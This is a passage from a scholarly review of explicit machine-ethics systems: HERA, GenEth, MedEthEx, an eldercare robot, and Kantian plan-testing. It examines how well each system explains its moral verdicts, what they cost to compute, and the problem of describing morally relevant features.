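HERA's definition of causation can also produce a false-sounding reason for an act. In one of the 2017 cases, a boat will sink under its load and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throws the biggest one into the sea. Lindner and colleagues note that throwing him overboard doesn't count as causing his death, because he would have drowned anyway, and the principle of double effect permits it. The do-no-harm principle would also permit it under this definition, and HERA's reason would be that throwing the man overboard doesn't cause his death. Most people would rightly dispute that. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation for awkward cases but don't use them.

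A small error in the utilities can have an equally odd effect. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home run by Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. A fire breaks out at night, and people need the lights on to see their way out. The developers gave people's safety a utility of 10 and the lights a utility of −1, because lighting uses electricity. The principle of double effect forbids using anything bad as a means to something good. Having the lights on counted as bad and was a means to getting everyone out, so the system did not evacuate people.

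Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that having the people affected read and approve a model isn't enough, since many of them would have missed the problem. The case also shows that extracted reasons can help developers find errors in a model. The bare verdict that evacuation was impermissible would have left them searching for the cause. A reason in HERA's style, that the lights being on is bad and is a means to people's safety, leads them directly to the −1 because it is faithful to the model but absurd.

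The developers of Juno couldn't agree on a satisfactory way to fix the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. That would make it a side effect and the evacuation permissible, even though nothing about the house or the fire would have changed.

Someone has to build each of these models by hand. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) praises HERA for its flexibility between moral theories but objects that an agent can't change its causal graph in response to new information or a new environment. The 2017 paper partly addresses this by letting a robot learn utilities. In one example, the robot doesn't know whether baking a cake or killing three people is good. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, its confidence that utilitarianism permits baking rises from 0.5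 to 0.8. However, the robot doesn't learn any new causal equations. Muskalla, in *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, considers it infeasible to enter every reason for action by hand and proposes a first step towards deducing reasons automatically.

### When two deaths each settle the verdict

Suppose that pulling the lever would kill both people. Under the do-no-harm principle, there are now two sufficient reasons against it:

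- Person 1's death is bad, and pulling causes it.
- Person 2's death is bad, and pulling causes it.

Philosophers call such a verdict "overdetermined", since either death would have been enough. Pulling would be permissible only if something about both deaths were different. Every necessary reason is therefore an "or" statement, for example that pulling causes person 1's death or person 2's death. HERA needs a sufficient reason that contains both halves of such a statement, but there is none, because each sufficient reason is about one person only. HERA therefore can't give its most natural kind of answer in the case where the objection to pulling is strongest.

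Lindner and Möllney accept that such reasons don't always exist, and recommend using the other two kinds instead. Neither is very satisfactory here. A sufficient reason includes only one of the two deaths. The necessary reason is that the lever kills one person or the other, and someone who knew of both deaths would hardly object in those terms.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, found a better answer when they extended the method from single acts to plans. In their example, the deontological principle is applied to a plan with three actions. Two of the actions are inherently bad, and either one is enough to rule out the plan. The program finds a smallest set of statements that includes at least one from every sufficient reason (a "minimal hitting set") and reports every statement in it.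 It can then explain that the plan is impermissible because both actions are bad, so the user knows to avoid both.

For the lever, one such set consists of the statements that pulling it causes person 1's death and that pulling it causes person 2's death. One of Lindner and Möllney's statements joins these with "or", but since both are true, the program can join them with "and", as a person would. Similarly, a robot that stops for two drowning children could cite both, although it would have stopped for either one alone.

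### What it costs to compute

HERA finds reasons by brute force, using a SAT solver to list every way of making the formula true. It discards combinations that make no sense, such as an act that is both good and bad, and reduces each of the rest to its minimal sufficient parts. Explaining why the bystander may refrain was very fast under the do-no-harm principle, but took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer under the principle of double effect, which has five conditions. Lindner and Möllney concede that this is too slow for a robot that has to answer in real time.

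Finding even one prime implicant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every formula. De Colnet and Marquis (2023) explain in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* that a formula has a prime implicant only if there is some way to make it true, and determining whether there is one is already NP-hard. The number of prime implicants can also be enormous, on the order of 3ⁿ/n for some formulas with n variables.

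Reaching the verdict can be hard too, at least for plans. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) worked out how much computation several principles require. The deontological principle, which gives the least informative reasons, also requires the least computation. A program checks each action once, so the time grows modestly with the length of the plan. For the do-no-harm principle, a program may have to consider leaving out every possible combination of actions to see whether some harm was avoidable, and this problem is co-NP-complete. Utilitarianism requires a comparison with every state the agent could have reached and is PSPACE-complete, which experts believe is harder still.

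Faster methods for finding reasons exist. Lindner and Möllney note that do-no-harm formulas have an especially simple form that specialised algorithms could exploit. De Colnet and Marquis show that once a formula has been converted into a certain kind of circuit, a program can produce its prime implicants one after another, with a guaranteed limit on the time this takes. A user could then stop as soon as one explanation was good enough. But they also give evidence that it is harder to produce only the prime implicants that are true in a given case, which are the ones HERA requires.

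Existing programs tend to list all the prime implicants and then discard the unsuitable ones, as HERA does. Liem and Dubslaff (2026), in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants*, instead store the whole set in a compressed diagram and filter it there without writing out the list. One of their filters keeps the prime implicants that cover at least one situation of interest. If the only situation of interest were the bystander at the lever, this filter would keep exactly HERA's sufficient reasons.

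### Trying the explanations on people

Krarup and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people. They recruited 300 people online and analysed answers from 245. Participants read a robot's verdict on the usual trolley problem, with five people on one track and one on the other, together with a reason drawn from the deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm principle. They then predicted the robot's verdict on a new case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

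The deontological and utilitarian groups both read that pulling the lever was permissible, but they were given different reasons. The deontological group read that "pulling a lever is not inherently bad", and the utilitarian group read that five saved lives are better than one. The deontological group thought it much less likely that the robot would approve of pushing the man, so the reasons affected what people expected of the robot even when the verdict was the same.

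This counts in favour of a sentence that fails the content test. "Not inherently bad" names no feature of the case, but people could tell from it what kind of principle the robot used. They could supply for themselves that pushing a man to his death is inherently bad, which the robot could not do unless someone had entered it in the model. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that the study is limited to a few simple principles and one explained dilemma. Every group received some reason, so the study cannot show how well people would have predicted from a verdict alone.

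Half the participants got a contrastive explanation, which also covers the alternative. Given a question such as "Why refrain rather than pull?", the system constructs a plan in which the lever is pulled, extracts the reasons for both verdicts and presents them together. These explanations were not significantly better than the shorter ones, perhaps because people infer the contrast themselves. They also don't fully meet the balance test. Under the do-no-harm principle, the robot explains that refraining doesn't cause five deaths and that pulling causes one, but it never mentions saving five people as a reason to pull.

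*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants. Participants disapproved less of robots that cited the norms and values their action had upheld than of robots that merely explained the action. This was true even of participants who thought the action wrong. The result is encouraging for anyone building robots that justify their actions, although a made-up justification might well have worked just as well.

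### Weighing possible cases in a hospital

HERA treats the facts in its model as certain, and neither of the principles worked through above weighs one consideration against another. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) starts from a case where both limits matter. A care robot serves three hospital patients and has to recharge its battery. When a patient calls, the robot isn't told whether they want a glass of water or need resuscitation. The designers withhold this information because patients might otherwise exaggerate to get served first, so the robot has to rely on probabilities alone.

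Baum and colleagues argue that maximising expected utility isn't enough. Suppose one patient needs resuscitation now, but helping would leave the robot with too little power to reach its charger, and several other patients will probably need resuscitation later. Leaving to recharge might maximise expected utility, but nobody who watched the robot leave would trust it again. So they add a ranked list of moral principles, such as that the robot must answer a high-priority call. This list, which they call a "deontic filter", removes impermissible options before the robot picks the remaining one with the highest expected utility.

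The filter works only if the robot knows what the call is about. When it doesn't, the robot builds an argument for every possible case and every principle that applies to it. One argument might be that the patient may need resuscitation and high-priority calls must be answered, so the robot should go. Another might be that the patient may only want water and the battery is too low to get there and back to the charger, so the robot should recharge. The strength of each argument depends on how probable the case is and how important the principle is. The robot combines these strengths to choose an action, and stores the whole graph of arguments.

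An explanation drawn from this graph could do well on all four tests. It could give the chance that the patient was dying as the deciding consideration, the low battery as the one it outweighed, and the strength of each. An explanation based on HERA's do-no-harm principle would not mention the low battery unless running out of power counted as a harm that the robot caused.

Baum and colleagues leave open how to generate explanations from the graph, a step that Lindner and Möllney worked out for HERA. Baum's group calls explanations a "byproduct" of deciding by argument, and warns that arguments reconstructed after a learned system has chosen might not reflect its true reasons. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes an agent split into three modules, which builds on the group's later work, and reports trial versions for reinforcement learning and for language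 models.

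## GenEth: a principle learned from ethicists' judgements

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a program to learn a principle from cases on which ethicists agree, rather than apply one already written down, as HERA does. They first tried a ready-made theory. Their program JEREMY, described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), multiplied each person's pleasure or displeasure by its probability and added up the results, in the spirit of the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. They moved on because this calculation can come out in favour of killing one person to save five.

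They preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 theory. Ross held that we have several "prima facie" duties, each of which binds us unless a stronger one overrides it. He listed seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, gratitude, justice, doing good (beneficence), not doing harm (nonmaleficence) and self-improvement. These duties work much like contributory reasons. You still have a duty to turn up for dinner even when the duty to save the child overrides it.

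Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, give the example of someone who has promised to clean their elderly parents' gutters when a friend calls from a broken-down car and reminds them that they owe her a favour. People may have no clear intuition about what to do, or may follow whichever intuition suits them, and a machine has no intuitions to follow. The Andersons borrow their solution from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed generalising from judgements about particular cases, testing the generalisation on further cases and revising it where it fails.

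### Four patients

MedEthEx, their medical adviser, deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy. Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of things like pain or irrational fear. Otherwise, accepting it scores +1.

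Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, taking the verdicts from a book on medical decisions and from the team's own ethicist. The last column below gives the right option's score minus the other's for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Patient | Right option | Differences |
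|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| 3. Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because he is depressed | try again | 0, +4, −2 |

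The program learns from these by inductive logic programming, a technique that finds logical rules to fit positive and negative examples. Each patient supplies one of each, because swapping the two options turns a right answer into a wrong one. At first the program sets the lowest possible bound on every difference, so that any option counts as preferable to any other. It then raises the bounds until they exclude all the negative examples. If this also excludes a positive example, the program adds another clause to cover it. One option is preferable to another if the differences between them meet every bound in at least one clause. MedEthEx ended up with four clauses:

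| Clause | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

In words, a doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean some harm or a serious loss of benefit. The Andersons report that this gives the right answer in the other 14 cases too, and they believe nobody had stated the principle before.

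In one of those other cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and understands the consequences, but this time the likely complications are not severe. Accepting scores −1, −1 and +2, and trying again scores +1, +1 and −1. The differences in favour of accepting are −2, −2 and +3, which satisfy clause 1. MedEthEx could therefore explain its advice like this: "Accept his decision, because he understands it and it is fully his own. The antibiotic would probably have prevented some complications and done him some good, but neither justifies pressing a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous, however much is at stake."

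Calling the complications mild would be inaccurate, because Clause 1 puts no limit on harm and the first training patient will probably die. For fully autonomous refusals, MedEthEx therefore has the same kind of fixed ranking as the virtue agent in the fable. It considers amounts only when the refusal is less than fully autonomous, and then only a large benefit justifies a second attempt.

### Clauses instead of weights

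Anderson and colleagues rejected a simpler program that would give each duty a weight and add up the weighted scores, because no set of weights can reproduce the ethicists' verdicts. Two of the training patients show why. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Trying again with the chemotherapy patient requires 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *n* + *b* must be greater than *a*. Accepting the first patient's refusal requires 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*, so *n* + *b* must also be less than three-quarters of *a*, which is impossible if it is greater than *a*.

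This depends on the scale, since suitable weights would exist if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 7 instead of 2. But clauses have another advantage for anyone who wants reasons because, unlike a total, they show which duty was decisive.

However, Anderson and colleagues point out that other sets of clauses would cover the same cases, and that theirs results from the program's bias towards restricting as few duties as possible. Clause 4, for instance, allows any amount of harm. A version that allowed no extra harm would give the same advice about all 18 patients, because trying again isn't the more harmful option for any of them. But the two versions would support different explanations, and the ethicists' verdicts can't show which is better.

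### Letting the ethicist name the features

GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) starts without any duties, whereas the team chose MedEthEx's in advance. An ethicist enters a case with two possible actions, marks one as preferable, and names the relevant features and how far each is present. GenEth infers a duty to maximise any feature present in the preferable action and a duty to minimise any feature present in the other.

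GenEth can also detect that a feature is missing. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to change a verdict, use a finer scale or name another feature. In one example, a patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and the ethicist decides that the system should leave them alone. Another patient doesn't respond to a reminder, and the ethicist decides that the system should notify someone. The two cases have the same scores until the ethicist adds lack of interaction as a feature.

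The Andersons' main example is a car that may take control from its driver. The morally relevant features are preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. From six cases, GenEth learned five clauses. One makes an action preferable if it is better at staying in lane, regardless of the other features, and another does the same for preventing imminent harm.

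Suppose a child runs into the road, the driver swerves into the next lane, and the automatic control would steer back. Taking control is better for staying in lane, but leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, so the principle ranks each option above the other and doesn't favour saving the child. If the system did steer back, "it kept the car in its lane" would accurately state its reason, but the reason would be a terrible one. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle. If an ethicist entered this one, GenEth would have to add a limit on harm to the clause about lanes.

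### A robot that warns before it tells the nurse

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine a robot called EthEl in an assisted living facility. A resident deep in conversation puts off taking his medicine, and EthEl accepts this because his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. Later, when he will soon be in pain without the medicine, EthEl reminds him again and tells a nurse when he ignores the reminder. The Andersons had already built a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. A doctor entered how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon, and the robot's scores changed over time. They believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

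Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, went on to build both simulated and physical versions. This robot considers seven duties:

- honouring commitments
- maintaining its readiness, mainly by keeping its battery charged
- minimising harm to the patient
- maximising good to the patient
- minimising non-interaction
- respecting autonomy
- preventing persistent immobility.

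The robot can charge itself, remind the patient about medicine, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go back to waiting for a task. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) works through a case in which the robot is fully charged and the patient has refused medicine after a reminder. These are the scores of the four actions that satisfy at least one duty, leaving out three duties on which all four score 0.

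| Action | Readiness | Minimising harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Charge | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wait for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The robot's principle has ten clauses. Under one of them, an action is preferable to another if it scores at least 1 higher on minimising harm, at most 1 lower on honouring commitments, at most 2 lower on the patient's good, and no lower on preventing immobility. This clause makes warning preferable to both charging and waiting. Another clause makes warning preferable to notifying, because the two differ only in autonomy and warning violates it less.

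The robot chooses by an explicit principle, but Liao and colleagues note that the existing version can't explain its choices, because much of the knowledge behind them is only implicit. They make this knowledge explicit as arguments. Each of the four actions has an argument for it, and whenever a clause ranks one action above another, the first action and the clause together attack the second action's argument. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so the system accepts it. They prove that the system accepts exactly the actions the robot could have chosen, which is good evidence that an explanation drawn from the arguments will be faithful.

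Their own explanation of the warning is that minimising harm to degree 1 overrides violations of good and autonomy to degree 1. This obscures how the robot decided, because the principle compares actions in pairs. Autonomy made no difference to the choice between warning and charging, because the clause that settled it sets no limit on autonomy. Only autonomy mattered in the choice between warning and notifying. A more faithful answer would be: "I warned you instead of going to charge because you could come to harm without your medicine. I warned you before telling the nurse because that interferes less with your decision." This passes the content and faithfulness tests, and it goes a long way towards passing the balance test because it gives the consideration that decided each comparison.

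To mention the medicine, though, the robot has to use the perceptions from which its scores are computed, because the +1 for minimising harm doesn't record what the harm is. These are yes-or-no perceptions such as "refused medication", and a decision tree trained on examples from the project's ethicist turns them into scores. Liao and colleagues' explanations of actions cite only the scores, but the robot could add the perceptions, and Liao and colleagues also propose a way to explain those. If the sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged, and also that it is abnormal, the robot can conclude that the battery is low and explain why it rejected the other reading.

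The design does better on relevance than a scoring function an engineer wrote alone, because an ethicist had to name each feature. But Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, find it odd that "readiness", which is mostly about battery charge, appears beside the much more abstract "good". They also ask what makes an ethical feature suitable. Presumably a flat battery matters morally only because a robot without power can't help anyone.

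### Asking five ethicists

To test the principles that GenEth had learned, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists a multiple-choice test and compared their answers with the system's. They called it an "Ethical Turing Test", after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. The 28 questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% of the questions were cases on which GenEth had trained.

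The five ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven questions, so their agreement rate was 85%. On every question, a majority of the five agreed with the system.

That is a respectable result, but most of the questions checked only whether outsiders accepted verdicts that GenEth had been given. The ethicists were asked only which action was preferable, not whether the system's reasons were good, and a system can match their verdicts for reasons they would reject. The Andersons expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to bring out the ethical features. It probably would, but the test would then be less able to reveal any wrong features in GenEth.

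### Whether a precedent is a reason

Suppose the man with the growth on his face asks why MedEthEx advised his doctor to keep pressing him, when it would have advised against this if the benefit were small. The system can cite clause 4, which requires a difference of at least 3 in beneficence, and the difference of 4 in his case. But the clause gives no reason for setting the threshold at 3, and a threshold of 4 would have produced the same advice for all 18 patients.

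The Andersons answer that the system can go back to the training cases. Each clause came from particular cases, and they wrote in 2014 that these cases can "provide support for a selected action through analogy". In their 2015 paper they go further and count the analogy as a justification.

GenEth displays a graph that links each clause to the cases that satisfy it. A similar graph for MedEthEx would link clause 4 to the man with the growth, but the threshold is as high as 3 because of the patient with the virus. He stood to gain a difference of only 2, and the ethicists wanted the doctor to leave him alone. His case falls under clause 2, so an explanation of the threshold has to cite both cases. Liao and colleagues leave the formal link between a principle and its cases for future work.

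If the system reports only that ethicists agreed about a similar case, it gives evidence that its advice is right but tells the patient nothing about his own situation. That fails the content test, as "rule 3 required it" does. The system does better if it spells out the similarity, for example by telling a new patient, "Like a man who refused surgery on his face, you have a great deal to gain, and your decision may not be fully your own." These facts about the patient are the reasons for trying again, and the precedent helps to show how strong they are.

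It does so only for people who accept the verdict on the earlier case. The Andersons rely here on consistency, since an action can't be right in one case and wrong in another that is the same in every ethically relevant way. Someone who thinks the doctor should have left the first man alone will want to know why the ethicists disagreed. Their reasons were that other people had repeatedly rejected the man, he had resigned himself to being an outcast, and the doctor thought surgery could transform his life. But the program learned from the numbers 0, +4 and −2, so it can't give those reasons unless someone stored them with the case.

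Tae Wan Kim and John Hooker object to building machine ethics on intuitions. The Andersons reply to a narrower worry, that ethicists may not agree. They point out that most ethicists reject relativism and that consensus has grown on questions such as slavery. Where disagreement remains, they expect their method to resolve it or at least locate it, and they would keep machines out of those areas until then. This policy makes patients less likely to dispute a precedent, but it gives the system nothing more to tell a patient who does. The policy also counts against their first application. They chose medical ethics partly because its experts agree more than others do, but the five ethicists disagreed most with GenEth about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment.

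## Kantian tests on an agent's stated reasons

A patient who disputes a precedent is disputing an ethicist's intuition. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, propose testing the agent's own reasons for consistency instead of relying on such intuitions. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, restate the tests and add examples. Two of the three tests are rooted in Kant, though the formulations are new.

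### Actions as conditional plans

A sneeze and a theft both have physical causes, but only the theft also has reasons. On Hooker and Kim's view, having reasons is what makes behaviour an action. They write every action as a conditional "action plan", whose conditions are the agent's reasons. Suppose someone sees watches in an open case in a shop, with no guards or cameras:

- C₁: I would like a new watch.
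- C₂: I can get away with stealing one.
- A: I will steal one.

The plan is C₁ ∧ C₂ ⇒ A, where C₁ and C₂ are the agent's conditions, ∧ means "and", and A is the theft. The arrow means that the agent regards the conditions as sufficient reason for the theft, not that they cause it or logically imply it. Each condition must also be necessary, so the agent might not steal if one were missing. An agent with more scruples might add the condition that nobody at the shop will lose their job.

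Programmers can easily code rules of this form, and Hooker and Kim expect a machine to explain its actions by citing the plans behind them. But they treat the programmer, not the machine, as the moral agent, and the tests determine whether the programmer can ethically give the machine a certain rule.

A plan must also be "maximal", meaning as general as the agent's reasoning allows. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who turns on the siren in heavy traffic when late for an appointment with the boss. If the driver would do the same when late to fetch the children from day care, the boss and the traffic aren't the real reasons. The real plan is to use the siren whenever being on time is important, the driver would otherwise be late, and nobody will do anything about it. This requirement serves much the same purpose as the faithfulness test.

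### Three principles

If certain reasons justify an act for me, they must justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Hooker and Kim derive their generalisation principle from this. I must be able to believe, rationally, that my reasons could still apply and I could still act on them if everyone adopted my plan. In slightly simplified notation, agent *a*'s plan passes if and only if:

◇P( ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

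The part that begins with ∀x means that everyone has the plan. C(a) means that the agent's reasons apply, and A(a) means that the agent acts. P means that all of this is physically possible together, and ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe that it is.

The watch thief fails the test because if everyone who wanted a watch and could get away with stealing one did so, the shop would put its watches under glass and hire guards, and C₂ would no longer be true. Kim and colleagues regard this as an empirical question, which researchers could investigate by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.

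The utilitarian principle requires an act that the agent can rationally believe produces at least as much total expected utility as any available alternative that satisfies the other two principles. The autonomy principle forbids a plan that conflicts with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Two plans conflict if their conditions can both hold but their acts can't both happen. For example, I violate your autonomy if I pull you back while you are crossing a clear road to catch a bus. I don't violate it if I pull you out of the path of a car you hadn't noticed, because your plan was to cross only if no cars were coming.

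### Telling the supervisor

Hooker and Kim apply the principles to the Andersons' patient who refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable. The Andersons would not notify anyone, because that would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim disagree, assuming that notifying produces more utility and is generalisable. They argue that it interferes with none of the patient's plans, because although the patient may prefer that the supervisor not find out, that preference is not a plan.

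Hooker and Kim then make the case harder by supposing that patients lose certain privileges if the supervisor learns of a missed dose. The proposed rule is now "If the patient has consented to notification and hasn't taken the medicine, tell the supervisor." They compare this rule with two plans a patient might have.

| Patient's plan | Could its conditions hold at the same time as the rule's? |
|---|---|
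| If I have taken my medicine and want my privileges, I will use them. | No, because the rule applies only to patients who haven't taken it. |
| If I haven't consented, haven't taken my medicine and want my privileges, I will use them. | No, because the rule applies only to patients who have consented. |

The rule therefore respects autonomy. Without the consent condition, it could apply to a patient with the second plan and would be unethical because it would interfere with that plan. The consent must be genuine, meaning that the patient understands the consequences and has realistic alternatives.

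A machine with this rule could tell the patient, "I told the supervisor because you hadn't taken your medicine, and you had agreed to this when you came here." The patient can dispute both facts. But the answer leaves out the comfort the medicine would have brought, because that figured only in the programmer's utility calculation. The machine would also give the same answer if missing the dose were dangerous. If the patient hadn't consented, the autonomy principle seems to forbid notification no matter how dangerous missing the dose was.

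### The dispute with the Andersons

Hooker and Kim argue that an intuition isn't an argument, and that morally irrelevant details of a situation can sway people's intuitions. They say ethicists do little better than anyone else, but concede in a footnote that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't study their intuitions directly. Kim and colleagues cite more direct studies. Hooker and Kim also object to keeping machines out of areas where ethicists disagree, because a machine may be unable to avoid them, and doing nothing is also a choice.

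The Andersons, whom Hooker and Kim quote, believe in "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". A better reply is that Hooker and Kim also rely on intuitions. Their verdict about the medicine depends on a definition of autonomy that protects plans but not preferences. A patient who feels betrayed will want to know why it leaves out preferences, and the definition seems hard to defend without appealing to judgements about cases like this one.

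Hooker and Kim also object to how the Andersons score autonomy. Suppose a company testifies falsely against a manager accused of fraud, so that she goes to prison and its share price rises. If 10,000 stockholders each gain one point, Hooker and Kim calculate that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid this. With one stockholder, −2 would be enough, and it is odd for the value of her autonomy to depend on how many people profit from violating it.

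This would be a good objection to a program that adds up scores, but the Andersons rejected such programs in favour of clauses. MedEthEx's clause for fully autonomous refusals sets no limit on how much benefit can be lost, and a similar clause could protect the manager no matter how many stockholders there were. Ethicists would still have to supply the verdict from which the program learned that clause.

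### What the plan mentions

The ambulance driver's narrow plan, about the boss and the heavy traffic, passes the generalisation test because those circumstances are so rare that the city wouldn't crack down even if every driver misused the siren in them. The general plan fails. An agent can therefore pass by adding details to its plan, and Hooker and Kim require maximal plans to prevent this. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022), which implements a version of Kant's test in a theorem prover, gives a starker example: "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." The plan passes because few people have that name. Singh acknowledges that the system has no way to determine which circumstances are morally relevant.

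Maximality is a good answer to a driver who adds details dishonestly, but not to one who really would misuse the siren only for the boss. A machine can easily be like the second driver. If its rule mentions the boss, it will turn on the siren only for the boss, and the machine may not contain the programmer's more general reason.

Leaving out a relevant feature is a worse problem. Suppose a programmer gives a robot the rule "If I have an appointment and stopping would make me late, I will keep going." The programmer tests this rule in advance and so can consider only the conditions it states. If every robot followed it, they could all still get to their appointments. Keeping going is nearly always best for everyone and normally compatible with other people's plans, so the rule passes all three tests. If the robot later passes a drowning child, it will keep going and truthfully report that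 it had an appointment.

If the conditions also include a drowning child whom the robot could save, keeping going no longer maximises utility. It probably also violates the child's autonomy, since Kim and colleagues hold that a driver who fails to brake for a pedestrian violates the pedestrian's autonomy. But keeping going still passes the generalisation test. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, points out that a world in which everyone ignores people in need is awful but possible. Kant's objection was that nobody could rationally will such a world, and Kim and colleagues don't test for that.

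The principles can yield the right verdict only if someone has first included the child in the plan. Maximality works against including the child, because it removes any condition that makes no difference to the agent, and the child makes no difference to this robot.

*Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022) traces this "problem of relevant descriptions" to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In Anscombe's example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. All four descriptions are true, but everyone could move their arms without contradiction, whereas a plan to poison people is likely to fail Kant's test.

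McDonald's main counterexample to the autonomy principle also depends on how the agents' plans are described. Two guests both plan to take the last slice of brie, and whoever gets there first thwarts the other without doing anything wrong. The principle forbids this if each guest's plan is "If there is a slice left and I want it, I will take it", but not if each plan adds the condition "and nobody reached the table before me", because the two guests can't both meet that condition.

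Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to prevent tailoring by limiting a plan to an action and its purpose, leaving out the circumstances. In Olson's logic, a plan is permissible if the action would still achieve the purpose when everyone adopted the plan. This is enough to distinguish a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life from a murderer who cuts someone to get her job. But Olson concedes that the murder might pass if the plan described it as destroying "a collection of cells", and that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

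### Herman's rules of moral salience

The philosopher Barbara Herman, who defends Kant, accepts that his test can't select its own input. Vaccarino Bremner explains that, for Herman, agents must already be able to recognise "the moral marks of their actions and circumstances". They do this using what Herman calls "rules of moral salience", which they learn through upbringing and which depend on their culture. Sanwoolu (2025) stresses that, unlike Ross's duties, these rules give a feature no moral weight and only mark it as needing moral attention. In the case of the drowning child, such a rule would make the agent notice the danger and include it in the plan, which Kant's test would then assess.

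To write such a rule for a robot, a programmer might start with "If someone nearby is in serious danger, every plan must mention it." The robot would then need a way to detect danger, and many other salient features are harder to detect. Another Kantian, Onora O'Neill, holds that noticing bullying is only a preliminary to deciding whether to intervene. Vaccarino Bremner replies that seeing something as bullying rather than teasing already suggests that one should intervene. If that is right, detecting bullying already involves part of the moral judgement.

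Features also interact. Vaccarino Bremner cites an example from Jonathan Dancy, a critic of moral principles. Causing pain is wrong, but it may not be wrong if the pain is a legal punishment, and it is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. A programmer who wanted to test every plan in advance would have to consider combinations of features, and twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. The robot could instead build and test plans as it went along, but it would have to work out what it is rational to believe about a world where everyone acts as it does, which Hooker and Kim leave to the programmer.

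Someone also has to choose the features. GenEth gets them from an ethicist, but if Hooker and Kim did the same, they would be relying on intuitions again. They write that their method calls on human judgement "only in matters of fact", although humans have to identify the maximal plans. Whether a robot's plan ought to mention a drowning child is not a matter of fact, unlike whether the ambulance driver would use the siren to collect the children.

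Sanwoolu suggests that a language model could supply the missing judgement. In 2024, Sanwoolu asked Google's Gemini to state and test the principle on which a man called Harry acted when he baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first version of the principle mentioned wasted energy and failed the test. When Sanwoolu asked for other versions, Gemini produced one in which Harry couldn't afford a better oven, which might pass, and one in which he would use the oven just this once and work towards something more sustainable, which probably would. Sanwoolu regards the mention of poverty as a simulated sensitivity to context. But the question contained nothing about Harry's finances or plans, so Gemini had made up the features that improved the verdict.

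### Powers's Kantian machine

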